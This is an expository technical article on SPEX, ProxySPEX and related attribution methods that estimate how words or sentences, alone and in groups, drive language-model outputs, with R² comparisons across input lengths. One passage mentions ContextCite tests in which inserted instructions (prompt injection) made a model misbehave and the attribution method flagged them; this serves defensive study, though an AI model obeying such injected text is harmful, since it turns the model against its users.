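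SPEX uses three sets of masks (C = 3), a number Kang and colleagues chose based on an earlier algorithm. In *SPRIGHT*, Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015) prove that three sets are very likely to be enough for K terms if each set has at least 0.41K bins. By that rule, 256 bins per set could handle about 630 terms. With 600 terms, about nine in ten would collide in any one set, and only about a quarter would be alone in at least one of the three, but repeated subtraction would still recover all of them. The proof assumes that the large coefficients belong to randomly chosen groups, that all other coefficients are exactly zero, and that the algorithm never misidentifies a bin. A language model satisfies none of these conditions exactly. With a hundred terms, which is typical of SPEX's surrogates for long film reviews, about a third would collide in any one set and only about 3 per cent would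 collide in all three.

### Fewer shifts with an error-correcting code

Shifting one unit at a time takes 300 shifts for 300 units, and each shift requires another 768 queries across the three sets. Identifying a small group of units takes far fewer shifts. For example, suppose a bin contains a single-unit term. We can number the units from 1 to 300 in binary, using nine digits, and have the i-th shift switch every unit whose i-th digit is 1. The i-th shift then changes the bin's sign exactly when the i-th digit of the unit's number is 1, so nine shifts identify the unit.

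This numbering doesn't work for pairs. Units 1 and 2, numbered 01 and 10, together produce the pattern 11, which is also the pattern of unit 3 alone. Telling such groups apart requires more shifts, which SPEX takes from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code.

In such a code, a sender adds p check digits to a message of n digits. Each check digit records whether a certain selection of message digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The selections ensure that any two complete codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions. A receiver can then correct up to t wrong digits by choosing the nearest codeword. (The appendix to the SPEX paper prints the relation between t and this minimum distance the wrong way round.)

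The message in SPEX is the group, written as n digits with a 1 for every unit in it. Each shift switches the units that one check digit covers, so a change of sign in the bin means that the check digit is 1. The shifts provide all the check digits but none of the message digits, which SPEX sets to zero. For a group of three units, three of these zeros are wrong. The decoder treats them as transmission errors and corrects them, which recovers the group. It uses the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard algebraic procedure, so it doesn't have to compare the pattern with every possible group.

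The number of shifts grows roughly as t log₂ n. Kang and colleagues set t = 5 because the large coefficients they encountered usually had fewer than five units. That setting requires 45 shifts for 216 to 466 units, which is close to the theoretical minimum of 35. Each shift gives one yes-or-no answer, so 34 shifts can distinguish only 17 billion groups, fewer than the 20 billion groups of up to five units.

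### Sign errors and the limit on order

In a language model, a bin also contains a huge number of small coefficients. Their sum changes from shift to shift and can give a bin the wrong sign, which produces a wrong check digit. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if

$$|T|+e\le t$$

where |T| is the number of units in the group and e is the number of sign errors. Both count against the same limit because the decoder has to correct the missing message digits as well as the wrong check digits. With t = 5, a single-unit term tolerates four sign errors and a term of order five tolerates none.

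This makes a large difference between terms with coefficients of equal size. Suppose that each of the 45 signs is wrong with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others:

| Units in the group | Sign errors allowed | Chance that one bin decodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% |
| 3 | 2 | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 0 | 40% |

A term needs to be decoded in only one of the three sets, which would raise the chance of recovering an order-five term to about 79 per cent if no other large term interfered. At higher error rates, the gap between low-order and high-order terms widens quickly.

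The error rate depends on how much of the output remains unexplained. If the output has a variance of 1 and the coefficients not yet found account for a quarter of it, spread over 256 bins, the interference in each bin has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the interference is roughly normal, a coefficient of 0.064, which explains 0.4 per cent of the variance, has the wrong sign in about 2 per cent of shifts. Smaller coefficients quickly become hard to detect, though the interference falls as SPEX subtracts the terms it finds.

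The procedure described so far is *hard decoding*, which reduces each of a bin's values to its sign relative to the unshifted value. This discards the values' sizes, which are useful because the sign is fairly reliable when a value is large but unreliable when it is close to zero. *Soft decoding* uses the sizes as well. SPEX's version, called a Chase decoder, lists the most likely sign patterns and tries them in order until one decodes. If the only wrong sign for an order-five term belongs to a value near zero, one of the first alternatives will probably correct it, so the term can be recovered.

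However, soft decoding cannot raise the limit on order. It changes only the check digits. The message digits stay at zero, so a group of six units always leaves at least six errors, one more than the code can correct. A SPEX surrogate contains no groups of more than five units because t is set to 5, so their absence provides no evidence about whether the language model has interactions of order six or higher.

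SPEX accepts a decoded group only if it passes two checks. The group must have the label of the bin it came from, which a random wrong group would have only once in 256 cases. Its sign pattern must also match the bin's values with a score above 0.9. SPEX then estimates the coefficient by reversing the expected sign changes and averaging over all shifts. Averaging cancels most of the interference, so the estimate is much more precise than any single value.

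A random value function adds further noise. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applies SPEX to a model that generates proteins, with a budget of 100,000 and a maximum order of five. Each evaluation draws 64 samples from the model and records either their average or their maximum score. At the same budget, the surrogates for the average tend to have a higher R² than those for the maximum. The paper suggests this may be because the maximum varies more.

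### Queries per prompt

The total number of queries is C × 2ᵇ × (p + 1), where the 1 stands for the unshifted masks. With C = 3 and b = 8, this is 768 × (p + 1). The last column below shows how many queries the same design would need with one shift per unit, for the longest prompt in each range.

| Input units | Shifts (p) | Queries, b = 4 | Queries, b = 8 | Queries with one shift per unit, b = 8 |
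|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 21,504 | 28,416 |
| 37–92 | 35 | 1,728 | 27,648 | 71,424 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 31,488 | 165,888 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 2,208 | 35,328 | 358,656 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 43,008 | about 1.5 million |

The number of queries rises slowly with length, by 3,840 each time the number of units roughly doubles. It is still high for a single prompt, because each query is a run of the language model and explaining one output takes 35,328 of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many when each run is slow or expensive. The purpose of ProxySPEX is to reduce that number.

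Reducing b lowers the number of queries but makes the bins noisier. Going from b = 8 to b = 4 cuts the number of queries by a factor of 16 but leaves only 16 bins per set, so more terms collide and the interference in each bin is about four times as large.

The design has no advantage for prompts of up to 14 units, because the formula gives more queries than there are masks and an experimenter could run every mask instead. For somewhat longer prompts, it may be practical to list all candidate groups and fit their Fourier coefficients by LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to zero. Twenty units have 1,350 groups of up to three, which a computer can handle easily. Kang and colleagues say that a more refined version of SPEX would probably choose between LASSO and decoding according to prompt length and expected order. SPEX becomes useful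 when there are too many groups to list. Its computing time grows approximately as s·d·n·log n for s terms of order up to d, whereas methods that list every group take time that grows at least as n^d.

### Earlier sparse transforms

Most of SPEX's parts were developed before it was applied to language models. Engineers call the Fourier expansion over masks the Walsh–Hadamard transform, and they wanted to compute it quickly for signals with few non-zero coefficients. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) describes an algorithm that finds K non-zero coefficients among N = 2ⁿ using on the order of K log₂(N/K) samples. According to the paper, the method is not robust to noise, and even rounding errors caused problems in very large simulations.

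Li and colleagues made the approach tolerate noise by treating a wrong sign like a wrongly received bit. One of their two designs shifts every unit from many random starting points and takes a majority vote on whether the sign changed, which requires a number of shifts proportional to n². The other uses shifts from an error-correcting code and requires a number proportional to n. SPEX has the same structure, but Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem in their paper.

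They don't give a detailed reason, but one likely difficulty is that Li and colleagues assume the large coefficients belong to groups drawn at random from all 2ⁿ. With 300 units, nearly all such groups have well over a hundred members. In the four-unit example that Li and colleagues use to explain their method, each row contains a single unit, which sorts the coefficients of random large groups evenly into bins. But if eight such rows were used for 300 units, about 92 per cent of all groups of three would contain none of the eight chosen units and would end up in the same bin. Random rows that each contain about half of the units spread both small and large groups evenly.

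Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions*, adapted the theory to small groups. For k coefficients of order up to d, their algorithm needs on the order of k·d·log n samples, so the number no longer grows in proportion to n. They also prove an error bound for a robust version, with no assumptions about the statistics of the noise. Their algorithm uses random rows of the kind SPEX uses, but choosing the shifts with BCH codes is new in SPEX. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work. They can say when a single bin will decode, but there is no proof that SPEX as a whole will find the important terms of a real model.

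In *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) showed how this kind of search can fail on ESM2, a model that scores protein sequences. They chose two sets of ten positions in a protein called GB1 and allowed any of the 20 amino acids at each position. That gives about 10¹³ possible sequences for each set, and they used about 7 million queries. Their algorithm, q-SFT, extends the sparse transform from two states per position to any number, and its code later became the starting point for SPEX's. The recovered terms reached an R² of 0.72 for one set and 0.66 for the other.

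All of those terms had order one or two. For the same positions, Tsui and Aghazadeh also calculated complete transforms with only two amino acids allowed per position, which takes just 1,024 queries. Interactions of order three or higher accounted for 3 per cent of the variance in one transform and 10 per cent in the other. These transforms cover a different set of sequences from the q-SFT calculation, so the percentages might not carry over exactly. Tsui and Aghazadeh nevertheless conclude that q-SFT missed higher-order terms because their coefficients were small relative to the noise. An R² of about 0.7 with no terms above order two therefore does not rule out higher-order interactions.

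### Why the version for AND interactions was too sensitive

In 2024, Kang and colleagues published a similar algorithm that looks for AND interactions directly. It also sorts terms into bins and subtracts those it identifies, but to identify them it hides a chosen set of units in every mask instead of using a shift. An AND term disappears if the set contains any of its units, so a bin with a single term either keeps its value or drops to zero. Finding the units from these results is a *group testing* problem, like finding a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples. For K terms of order up to t, the method needs on the order of K·t·log n queries. In simulations with 1,000 units and 100 AND terms at random positions, it recovered every term exactly.

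The theory models noise as an error of fixed size added to each bin's value. In an experiment, the errors enter through the model's outputs, and an AND bin magnifies them just as a single AND coefficient does. With b = 8, a bin whose label has four 1s combines 16 outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation ε, the bin's error has standard deviation 4ε. A bin labelled with eight 1s combines all 256 outputs, which raises this to 16ε. A Fourier bin averages 256 outputs, which reduces it to ε/16.

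The comparison is slightly unfair to the AND basis, because an AND term's weight is 4 times as large as its Fourier coefficients for a pair and 32 times as large for a group of five. After allowing for this, the Fourier bin's signal-to-noise ratio is still 16 times that of the AND bin with four 1s when the term is a pair, but only twice as high when it is a group of five. The orthonormal basis therefore helps most with the low-order terms that SPEX mainly searches for.

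Even if a model always gives the same output for the same masked prompt, the many small interactions outside the short list act like random noise when the algorithm looks for the large ones. In the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues expected that large models would require better robustness to small non-zero interactions. They later blamed the AND algorithm's failure in practice on its non-orthogonal basis.

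Even with a Fourier fit, errors in the recovered coefficients grow when SPEX converts them to AND terms. The AND term for a group of three is −8 times a sum of Fourier coefficients, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient changes the AND term by 0.08. For a group of five, the same error changes the term by 0.32.

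## How much single units and interactions explain as inputs grow

The SPEX experiments measure R² on inputs of 8 to about 2,000 units. They compare SPEX with an additive model at every length, which shows how much of the output single words or sentences explain by themselves.

### Three tasks and two small models

For the first task, Kang and colleagues combined 152 film reviews from an IMDb collection with 8 short ones from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They sorted the 160 reviews by word count into eight groups of 20. The units are words, and the model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment.

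In the other two tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, answers questions about a text. The experimenters stored its weights in 8 bits to save memory and asked for the shortest possible answers. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the units are the articles' sentences. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and the units are the passage's words. Each dataset contributes 100 examples. The preprint doesn't state how many fall into each length group, and the DROP groups it lists differ from those in its results.

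Every method had the same number of queries at a given input length, from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. The additive model, which Kang and colleagues call Banzhaf, is fitted by ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the weights towards zero. Its training masks are uniformly random, like the 10,000 test masks per input, so the model is fitted for the same prediction task that R² measures.

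Both language models are small, probably because so many runs can be prohibitive for a large one, as Butler and colleagues note.

### Scores by length

| Task and unit | Units per input | R² of additive model | R² of SPEX | Difference | Terms in SPEX surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 370 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 209 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 150 |
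| | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 118 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 114 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 100 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 86 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 82 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 56 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 59 |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 57 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 36 |
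| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 108 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 96 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 79 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 73 |

These averages come from the February 2025 preprint. Kang and colleagues' ICML poster from that July shows slightly smaller gains for long reviews. Its five labels, apparently for the groups from 64 words upwards, are 0.19, 0.16, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09, each 0.02 or 0.03 below the difference in the table. The gain for the longest HotpotQA inputs is 0.10 in both the preprint and the poster. In the abstract of the published paper, Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20 per cent over additive methods for large inputs. That figure roughly matches the absolute differences in R², but the relative improvements are larger. For example, 0.67 is 56 per cent more than 0.43.

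On reviews, the advantage of SPEX peaks at 32 to 63 words and then halves. On HotpotQA, it falls from 0.49 to 0.10. On DROP, it changes less regularly but is by far the smallest in the two longest groups. Differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring groups mean little, because each average covers only about 20 texts and the preprint's table gives no measure of spread. The groups also contain different texts and questions, which could explain why the DROP scores go up and down. Comparing two methods at the same length is safer, because both predict the same outputs.

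The number of terms in the surrogate also falls with length, from 370 to 82 on reviews. SPEX sorts coefficients into 768 bins at every length, and its R² falls along with the number of terms. The number falls because the search finds less, which doesn't mean that longer reviews need fewer terms.

The terms it does find still explain more of the variation than a larger set of single-word weights. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, about 100 terms reach an R² of 0.76, while an additive model with a weight for every word reaches 0.62. In the longest DROP passages, 36 terms reach 0.55, while more than 500 single-word weights reach 0.48. A few dozen groups of words therefore account for a large part of the variation, even in texts of several hundred words.

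### The variance that single units leave over

In reviews, interactions account for more of the variance as texts get longer, even though the advantage of SPEX shrinks. The best additive model captures exactly the variance due to single units, so the rest must come from interactions if the language model always gives the same output for the same mask. The additive score for reviews falls from 0.84 to 0.59, which means the share of the variance due to interactions rises from 16 to 41 per cent. That share falls from 62 to 47 per cent on HotpotQA and from 71 to 52 per cent on DROP, but remains large.

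Estimation error hardly affects these shares. Even the longest reviews require only about 2,000 single-word weights, and the experimenters had 43,008 queries to fit them. Errors in the weights would lower R² by about 0.02, by the usual least-squares approximation.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how much of the interaction variance SPEX recovers. In the longest reviews, single words can contribute at most about 0.59 to any surrogate's R². At least 0.12 of SPEX's 0.71 must therefore come from interactions, which is 29 per cent of the 0.41 due to interactions. The true share is probably higher, because a surrogate with 82 terms has to omit most single-word effects. For shorter reviews, the minimum is 78 per cent at 32 to 63 words, 51 per cent at 128 to 255 and 37 per cent at 256 to 511. On HotpotQA, it falls from 79 per cent in the shortest group to 21 per cent in the longest. For long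 inputs, the experiments therefore show how much of the variance is due to interactions much more clearly than which interactions are responsible.

An additive model reaches these scores only if it is fitted to the right target, so the negative scores below are not evidence that single units explain little. SHAP also gives each word one weight, but its R² on reviews drops from 0.62 at 8 to 15 words to −0.25 at 32 to 63, and to −17.31 in the longest group. Methods that extend the Shapley value to groups can fail in the same way. Faith-Shap, for example, scores −19.14 with terms up to order two on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, although it reaches 0.73 with terms up to order four.

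### Full fits of low order

For inputs of up to 63 units, Kang and colleagues also fitted surrogates with a weight for every group up to a given order, using a method called Faith-Banzhaf. Because the R² of the best surrogate of each order is a sum of variance shares, subtracting successive scores gives an estimate of how much each order contributes:

| Task | Units | Order one | Order two | Order three | Order four | Left over |
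|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 | not fitted | 0.02 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.22 | not fitted | not fitted | 0.10 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.24 | not fitted | not fitted | 0.47 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.06 | not fitted | 0.28 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.14 | not fitted | not fitted | 0.41 |

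The last column combines the effects of higher-order interactions with errors in the fitted weights. A third-order formula for 31 sentences has 4,992 weights, and fitting them to 21,504 queries by ordinary least squares would add an error of about 0.06. This error is small for the shortest inputs.

DistilBERT's sentiment score is clearly low-order on short reviews, where single words and pairs explain 96 per cent of the variance. Llama's answers to HotpotQA questions are less clearly low-order. For inputs of at most 15 sentences, groups of up to four sentences leave about 16 per cent of the variance unexplained. SPEX allows groups of up to five and still leaves 13 per cent unexplained, even though it uses more queries than there are possible masks for inputs of up to 14 sentences.

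Where a full second- or third-order fit is possible, it sometimes scores higher than SPEX. On HotpotQA, the third-order fit scores 0.72 at 16 to 31 sentences, compared with 0.67 for SPEX, and the second-order fit scores 0.59 at 32 to 63 sentences, compared with 0.57. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, the third-order fit scores 0.98 and SPEX 0.97, although a caption in the preprint states that SPEX outperforms every baseline on reviews. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) more accurately describes SPEX as matching the high scores of existing interaction methods. SPEX does so with far fewer terms. At 32 to 63 sentences, its surrogates have 79 terms on average, while a second-order fit has between 529 and 2,017.

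For inputs of 64 units or more, Kang and colleagues compare SPEX only with additive methods. They left out the full fits because computing time rises steeply with length. But a second-order formula for 64 to 127 units has only 2,081 to 8,129 weights, well below the number of queries available, so fitting one should be possible. This would show whether SPEX's advantage at these lengths depends on interactions of order three or higher.

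### Reviews longer than DistilBERT can read

The two longest review groups are weaker evidence than their length suggests. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a 1,500-word review doesn't fit, and the preprint doesn't describe how the experimenters handled such reviews.

A common solution is to cut the text off at the limit. Words beyond it would then have no effect, alone or in interactions, so a review of 1,500 words would effectively have about 500 units or fewer. This would fit the small changes across the last three groups, where R² falls from 0.76 to 0.73 to 0.71 and the number of terms from 100 to 86 to 82. Cutting the text could also create interactions unrelated to its meaning. The unknown-word token is one token, so masking a word that normally needs three makes room for two more at the end. A word near the limit might therefore be inside the model's window under one mask and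 outside it under another.

Another solution is to split a long review into pieces and average the results. Words in different pieces could not then interact, so the output would be simpler than if the model read the whole review.

Reviews of 256 to 511 words are less affected, though the longest may also exceed the input limit. DROP is not affected because Llama-3.2 accepts much longer inputs. The most reliable SPEX result for texts of more than 500 words is therefore the R² of 0.55 on the longest DROP passages, much lower than the 0.73 for reviews of the same length.

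### Removing a few units

In the removal test, Kang and colleagues hide the three to seven units that each method's surrogate selects as most influential. They divide the absolute change in the output by the size of the output on the full text.

At 32 to 63 units, SPEX does about as well as second-order methods on reviews and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. At 64 to 127 units, it does better than every additive method. Interaction terms therefore help find influential units as well as predict outputs for random masks. The plotted results stop at 127 units, so they do not show whether this holds for several hundred.

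The effect of removing the most influential units differs greatly between tasks. In the plots on the poster by Kang and colleagues, removing a few words from a review changes the sentiment logit by roughly 80 to 220 per cent of its original size, in many cases enough to reverse the classification. On DROP and HotpotQA, the changes are only about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent, so even the units selected as most influential hardly affect the score of Llama's original answer when the rest of the prompt stays in place. A surrogate can have a good R² on such a task and still describe differences that matter little when the prompt is nearly complete.

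### Human-labelled sentences

In HotpotQA, people have labeled the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three in these examples. Kang and colleagues take the ten most important interactions from a surrogate, calculate the fraction of labeled sentences in each, and average the ten fractions. SPEX scores higher than two methods that fit every group of up to three sentences. Its lead is 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 queries, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504.

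The rates are low, on a plot whose scale ends at 30 per cent, but they could not reach 100 per cent. Two labelled sentences form only three non-empty groups, so at least seven of the ten interactions must contain an unlabelled sentence. The labels also mark the sentences a person would need, whereas the model may have used others or answered from memory.

In one example with 128 sentences, the question is on which day of the week a magazine appears, given only that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. The answer requires connecting the actor to the magazine *TV Choice* and that magazine to Tuesday. The top third-order interaction in the SPEX surrogate consists of exactly the three labelled sentences. There are more than 340,000 possible groups of three, so the match is very unlikely to be chance, but this is a single example and Kang and colleagues give no R² for it.

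### The trolley problem without an R²

The only SPEX analysis of a commercial language model uses a modified version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the modified version, the trolley is heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejects the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time.

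Kang and colleagues masked words in the story and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gives the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX finds a negative fourth-order interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words also appear in the original trolley problem, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it.

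The GPT-4o mini example has no reported R², so readers cannot tell whether the surrogate predicts most of the model's responses to masked versions of the story or very few of them. The story has fewer than 50 words, so even a high R² would be evidence only about a short prompt.

They also tried the same story on the smaller Llama-3.2 model, which answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. In that surrogate, many words of the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, have negative single-word terms. Deleting the sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 per cent. This check is useful because it tests a prediction on readable text instead of half-masked text. The improvement is surprising given what the sentence says, since the warning is a reason not to pull the lever and should have made the correct answer easier.

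### Additive models of several hundred sentences

Five months before the SPEX preprint, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) fitted additive models to contexts of up to 872 sentences to identify which sentences had caused a model to make a particular statement. The largest contexts were whole Wikipedia articles, averaging 166 sentences in one dataset and 103 in another. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset.

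One method deletes each sentence with 50 per cent probability, records the log-odds of the original statement, and fits one weight per sentence by LASSO. With only 32 masks (random sets of deletions), the fitted weights already predicted the effect of deleting sentences better than scores based on attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. So few masks can be enough if few sentences matter. In theory, if the effects are additive, finding k influential sentences out of d takes on the order of k·log d masks.

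In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences account for most of the variation. The outputs form four clusters, one for each combination of these two sentences. Removing both changes the log-odds by about the sum of the separate changes, so the additive model fits well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also deleted each sentence in turn in summarization and question-answering tasks, and counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement. There were usually few such sentences, even in long contexts.

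These results seem more favourable to additive models than the SPEX table, where the additive score on HotpotQA never exceeds 0.53. Part of the difference is due to the measure, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, not R². For a least-squares fit, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so an R² of 0.53 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.73. An additive model can therefore rank masks fairly well while leaving almost half of the variance unexplained. The experiments also differ in that ContextCite deletes sentences instead of replacing them with unknown-word tokens, explains one sentence of the response at a time, and works with log-odds.

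The fit was worse when words were the units, with lower rank correlations for word-level weights on DROP than for sentence-level weights on the other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. More words than sentences may matter for a statement, or words may depend on one another more strongly. The SPEX results favour the second explanation. Its additive model for DROP was fitted to tens of thousands of queries, which is enough to estimate every word's weight whether or not most are zero, but it still scored only 0.29 to 0.48. This evidence is indirect because the two studies used different models and different replacements for hidden words.

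Additive models also struggle with repeated information. If three sentences contain the same fact, deleting one or two of them may have no effect because the language model can use a remaining copy. This is an OR interaction of order three, and the best additive model explains only 43 per cent of its variance over random masks. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss all three, so the count of influential sentences could be too low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their additive model to fail in such cases and recommend holding back a few masks to check its predictions.

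An additive model works best when one unit dominates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injection, inserting instructions into a text to make the language model misbehave. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the injection succeeded in 91 texts, and the inserted text had the highest weight in 90 of them. In two smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, it had the highest weight in 90 and 85 per cent of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the injection had only partly affected the response.

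When the sentence-level comparison was repeated with Llama-3-70B on news summaries and HotpotQA, using 32 masks, the additive model again did better than the other scoring methods, so its advantage persists in a larger model. Rank correlations don't show whether it explains the same share of the variance.

### Single words in documents of thousands

With several thousand words, even finding the important single words becomes difficult. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes-or-no questions about scientific papers and legal contracts, including one contract of 6,000 words. They ran ordinary LIME on all the words with 1,000 masks, deleted the highest-scoring words, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The reported drop was 0 for both models and both kinds of document, even when they deleted 100 words.

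Liu and colleagues call this problem *attribution dilution*. With 1,000 queries for 6,000 weights, random errors are spread over thousands of irrelevant words and hide the few that matter. A shortage of queries may not be the whole explanation, because the theory behind ContextCite suggests that 1,000 masks could be enough to find ten words with large separate effects, at least with a suitable sparse fit. Single words may instead have almost no effect on a half-masked contract. A ten-word clause survives intact in only 1 of 1,024 random masks, so if the answer depends on the complete clause, nearly every query would give the same result. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

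Their solution is to reduce the number of units in stages. First, a smaller model, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, replaces the expensive one. LIME uses it to score whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and scores the sentences inside them. The final stage queries the expensive model and masks only words in the selected sentences, leaving the rest of the document intact. For GPT-4o on contracts, deleting the ten highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.22, and deleting 100 lowered it by 0.75. On scientific papers, deleting 100 words lowered it by 0.41.

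Dilution was less severe in shorter texts. On film reviews averaging 228 words, LIME already worked for Qwen3-235B-A22B, and narrowing the set of masked words improved the deletion score by 11.4 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues started with the full set, removed words one at a time and reported the stage with the best score. That score could not be worse than the full set's, so part of the gain is built into the comparison.

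The method finds influential words in much longer documents than SPEX has handled, but its results do not extend the R² table. The final surrogate has no interaction terms, and it predicts only the effect of removing words in a few sentences from an otherwise complete document, not the effect of masks that hide the other paragraphs. Liu and colleagues also report no R². Their deletion scores show that the selected words matter together, but not how much of the effect is additive.

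## Using nested interactions to need fewer queries

SPEX needs about 35,000 queries for one 300-word prompt because it has to find every large Fourier coefficient separately. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, relies on the fact that when a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words inside the group usually do too. A search can therefore start from single words and extend only those with large coefficients.

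### How often large terms are nested

Butler and colleagues measure this regularity with the *direct subset rate*. They take the k groups with the largest coefficients, remove one unit at a time from each group, and record what fraction of the resulting smaller groups are also among the k. The rate is the average of these fractions:

$$\mathrm{DSR}(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{T}\frac{h(T)}{|T|}$$

The sum runs over the k groups, and h(T) is the number of units whose removal from T leaves another group on the list. The constant term counts as 1 because it has no units to remove. In the paper's example, the four largest terms are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. Removing the only unit from {1} or {2} leaves the constant, which is on the list, so both count as 1. Removing unit 3 from {1,3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing unit 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so {1,3} counts as ½. The rate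 is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

An appendix adds two related measures. The *staircase rate* is the share of terms that can be built up one unit at a time, in some order, without leaving the list. The *strong hierarchy rate* is the share of terms whose subsets are all on the list. For the same four terms, the three measures give different results:

| Term | Direct subsets on the list | Can be built up step by step | All subsets on the list |
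|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

The evidence comes from 20 inputs from each of two tasks. One is the film-review task from the SPEX experiments, with reviews of 256 to 512 words. In the other, the model CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, and each input has 60 to 85 units, made up of 48 image patches and the words of the caption. The direct subset rate is above 80 per cent in both tasks for every list length tested, from 8 to 256 terms. The staircase rate is close to 100 per cent, and the strong hierarchy rate falls somewhat as the list gets longer.

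A direct subset rate of 80 per cent is weaker evidence of nesting than it seems, because single-unit terms count as fully nested whenever the constant is on the list. Suppose a list of 64 terms contains the constant, 45 single words and 18 pairs, with only one word of each pair also listed on its own. The direct subset rate would be 86 per cent and the staircase rate 100 per cent, although half of the words in the pairs are missing from the list. The strong hierarchy rate would be 72 per cent, so it is the most informative of the three. Even that rate can be high for trivial reasons in the CLIP task, where a list of 256 terms has room for all the single-unit terms. Comparing the rates with those of randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would show how much of the nesting is due to the model.

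Some nesting also follows from the choice of basis. A single AND or OR interaction has Fourier coefficients of equal size on every non-empty subset of its group, so its spectrum is always nested. High rates of nesting are therefore expected if a model's interactions resemble ANDs and ORs, and they do not show that the words in an important group also matter separately.

The choice of models and inputs also limits the finding. Butler and colleagues obtained the coefficients by running SPEX until its surrogate had an R² above 0.9. The surrogates reached this for DistilBERT and CLIP, but neither model generates text. In the earlier experiments, SPEX surrogates for Llama's answers on HotpotQA and DROP stayed far below an R² of 0.9 on inputs of these lengths, and there are no nesting rates for those answers. SPEX also finds low-order terms more easily than high-order ones, so it could have missed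 a large fifth-order term whose subsets don't have large coefficients.

SPEX earlier averaged an R² of 0.76 on long reviews. Some of the runs described above passed 0.9 on reviews of this length, so a more accurate sparse surrogate exists, and at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the search. R² keeps rising as more terms are added, so the best few terms alone do not reach 0.9.

### Why trees find nested terms

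ProxySPEX masks each unit with probability one half, queries the model, and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. A decision tree predicts the output from a series of tests on the mask, such as whether it keeps the word "never". The fitting procedure is greedy, choosing at each point the test that most reduces the squared error. Boosting then fits another tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of its prediction to the running total, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

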